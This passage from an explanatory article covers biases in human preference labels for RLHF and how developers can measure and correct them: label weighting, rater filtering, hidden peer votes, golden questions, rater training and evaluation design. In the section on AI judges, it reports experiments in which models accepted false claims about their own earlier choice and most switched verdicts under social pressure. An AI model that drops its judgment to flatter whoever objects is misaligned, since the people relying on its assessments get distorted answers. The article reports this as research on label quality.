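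On the larger of two datasets, the AI system answered 42% of test questions correctly before fine-tuning. Ordinary training on the biased labels lowered this to 2%, while the new method raised it to 68%. The new method can overturn a three-to-one majority because three labels with a β of 0.05 have less combined influence than one with a β of 0.95.

The gains depended on how well the judge identified each type of bias. For the 21 types it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For four types where it did little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 examples of each type to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong, so the method needs a few known answers.

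Horter and colleagues' judge is given the prompt, the responses and the label, but not what the rater saw beforehand. Their data include "anchoring," but this means fixating on something within the question, such as a first diagnosis. If a rater chose the second of two good poems because a colleague had, the judge could not tell from the poems. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI system overrules people's stated choices. They defend the method because psychologists have established that people reason badly in these situations, but that defense is weaker for matters of taste.

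Lowering β also increases the reward gap that the labels imply. If raters choose the longer response 62% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 0.5 when every label has a β of 1, but about 1.0 when every label has a β of 0.5. A developer who wants labels to count less without changing the gap should multiply each label's loss by a weight instead.

For conformity, the rater equation gives such a weight. A label that agrees with the visible vote gets a weight of exp(-m), and one that disagrees keeps its full weight. In the earlier example, where m was 1 and everyone saw a vote for B, 35 of 100 labels favored A and 65 favored B. Each label for B now counts as 0.37, so the 65 labels count as 24, and A's share returns to about 60%. The same calculation works for a and k. The accuracy of the weights depends on the estimate of m, and no published study appears to have tried them on preference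 labels.

### Removing raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the less consistent raters from the PluriHarms data changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

In the simulation behind the 18.6% figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Some verdicts would also have changed if the researchers had dropped half of the raters at random, since five people are a small sample.

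The direction of the change matters more than its size. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so keeping only those raters would make an AI system stricter. That would be an improvement only if their ratings were closer to what people really think, which their consistency doesn't establish.

The consistency measure may also penalize careful judgment. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 30 and every self-harm prompt a 90 will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a harmless privacy question from a dangerous one. Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear divide between good and bad raters, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

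Filtering can also remove raters who are honestly ambivalent. Suppose half of the raters choose A 90% of the time, and the other half see no real difference and choose it 50% of the time. Together they choose A 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85. The ambivalent raters will often contradict themselves on repeated pairs and fail a consistency test, which a sticky rater will pass easily. Removing the ambivalent raters raises the gap to 2.2. Removing people who disagree with the majority similarly erases minority tastes.

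It is safer to remove raters for reasons that don't depend on their opinions, such as pressing the same button every time or failing questions with obvious answers. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, the raters who failed such checks also showed by far the strongest pull toward their previous score.

### Preventing the distortion

To estimate m, a developer has to hide peer labels from some raters. Once the software can do that, hiding them from everyone is usually simpler than correcting the labels afterwards. Correction is more useful for data that already exists, or where raters can't avoid seeing earlier choices, as in long conversations.

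A few clean labels can also be more useful than many distorted ones. Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the earlier bias of 0.5 toward longer responses. For two equally good responses, the typical random error is about as large as that bias with 16 independent labels, but only 0.1 with 400.

Hiding other raters' votes until the rater has answered has the best evidence behind it. In Eickhoff's larger comparison, it raised accuracy by about 10 points. A developer who wants raters to learn from one another can reveal the votes afterwards.

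Giving each rater the items in a different order takes almost no extra work when the items are unrelated, and it keeps anchoring from causing the same errors across raters. The evidence for this comes mostly from the harm done by fixed orders, since no study appears to have compared separate and fixed orders on preference labels.

Hidden repeats measure inconsistency but don't prevent it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings costs $250 at $0.50 per rating. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one rater, but that is optimistic when raters choose between two responses. If a rater's true agreement rate is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats could easily be off by 20 points, which is the gap between that rater and someone who answers at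 random and agrees 50% of the time. All 500 repeats together would estimate the group's average agreement rate to within about 4 points.

Test questions identify careless raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the task. They used a reward model to find pairs where one response was clearly safer. Ninety people each judged nine pairs, two of which were test questions, and received a bonus if they got both right. For half of them, the test questions included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1."

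| Type of test question | Accuracy on other pairs if the rater passed | If the rater failed |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Realistic test questions separated the groups by 11 points, compared with 7 for the other type. However, each person's accuracy came from only seven pairs, so a single answer changed it by 14 points, and the difference between the two types could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also had no group without test questions, so they can't show that the questions made people more careful. A developer who selects test questions with a reward model should check them by hand, or raters could lose bonuses for disagreeing with that model's biases.

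Training raters is a more ambitious approach. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Participants knew how many points each event was worth. The researchers taught one group to judge routes by the points collected so far, and another to judge them by how close each decision was to the best available one. Ten people in each group then labeled 50 pairs of routes.

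Training made both groups follow the rule they had learned more closely than an untrained group did. When other participants learned a rule on one game and then judged routes in another game, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the calculations for the other rule tired people out. Simply changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also had a small effect in the intended direction.

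These results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests appear to treat labels from the same person as independent. Training raters also didn't always improve the reward model. When people were trained on the points rule in the original game, the rewards learned from their labels led to worse routes than those learned from untrained people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the points rule, under which several different rewards can fit the same labels equally well. They didn't test whether training reduces anchoring, stickiness or conformity. For AI responses, training could help raters apply the same definition of "helpful," but it could also replace their preferences with the developer's.

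*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists 12 questions that a developer can work through before collecting data. The questions include whether the task reveals other people's evaluations and whether raters might use an earlier item as a reference point. The checklist can identify a risk, but the developer still needs an experiment to measure it.

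### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge can assess each pair in a new conversation, without seeing earlier pairs or other verdicts. This sets a, k and m to zero by design, which is impossible with people. But the advantage disappears if the conversation includes the judge's own earlier answers or anyone else's opinion.

Wu tested this with fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. In one condition, the next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other response. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement 4% to 33% of the time.

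To object, a model may only need to look back at the text of the conversation. When Wu had the models give their first choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the model which response it had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models tested correctly in this condition, the median switching rate was 91%. Some of this switching could be reasonable deference to a user on a question of taste, but a label that changes when someone objects is a poor measure of quality. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the rates may no longer apply.

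These numbers are a reason for caution about panels in which AI judges read one another's verdicts before voting. Each AI judge, like each human rater, should answer before seeing the others' verdicts. The numbers aren't error rates for AI labels in general, because ordinary labeling systems don't challenge a judge's answer.

Even when AI judges are isolated, verdicts from one model repeat the same biases, which may be less of a problem with groups of people. Those biases can come from the human preference labels used to train the judge, and replacing the raters with it would then preserve their errors. AI judges are better suited to flagging doubtful labels for people to check than to deciding what people prefer.

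### Testing whether a correction helped

A developer should start by collecting several independent labels for each pair in a random sample. Raters should see no peer labels or reminders, and each should get the pairs in a separate order. The sample has to be random because hand-picked pairs tend to be easier. The developer should not use any of it for training or estimating the correction.

The developer should first test whether the corrected labels predict the clean ones better than the raw labels do. Accuracy barely changed when Wu flipped a tenth of the labels, so the developer should also check the predicted probabilities. For example, among pairs where the corrected data imply a 70% preference for one response, about 70% of the clean labels should favor that response.

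It is also worth reading some of the changed labels by hand. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that marked the wrong response as preferred in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by inspecting the data, months after the dataset's release.

The next step is to train one set of reward models on the raw labels and another on the corrected ones, with the same pairs, settings and number of random starting points. If the correction removes 30% of the labels, a third set should use the raw data with a random 30% removed. This separates the effect of choosing better labels from the effect of having fewer. It is also useful to compare the correction with spending the same money on extra labels. If the raw-label and corrected-label models disagree on 10% of test pairs, the developer needs about 2,000 test pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference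 in accuracy.

Finally, the developer should fine-tune the same starting model with each reward model and have new raters compare the results without knowing which is which. The developer should adjust the penalty for moving away from the starting model separately for each system, until both have moved equally far. If both had the same penalty, a correction that raised every reward gap from 0.85 to 1.10 would have the same effect as cutting the penalty by 23%, and the corrected system would change more for reasons unrelated to label quality. Detecting a 55-to-45 preference between the two systems takes about 800 independent comparisons.

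Several results would suggest that the correction went too far:

- **The distortion changes direction.** If m is 0.5 and the developer corrects for 1, equally good responses will appear to lose whenever a visible vote favored them.
- **The gaps are too wide.** The corrected reward model predicts 90% agreement on pairs where clean labels agree only 75% of the time.
- **Disagreement disappears.** Corrected labels are more unanimous than those of raters who worked independently, or one group of raters loses far more labels than others.
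- **A feature becomes a handicap.** The reward model starts to prefer short wrong answers to long correct ones, as some did in Fein and colleagues' tests.
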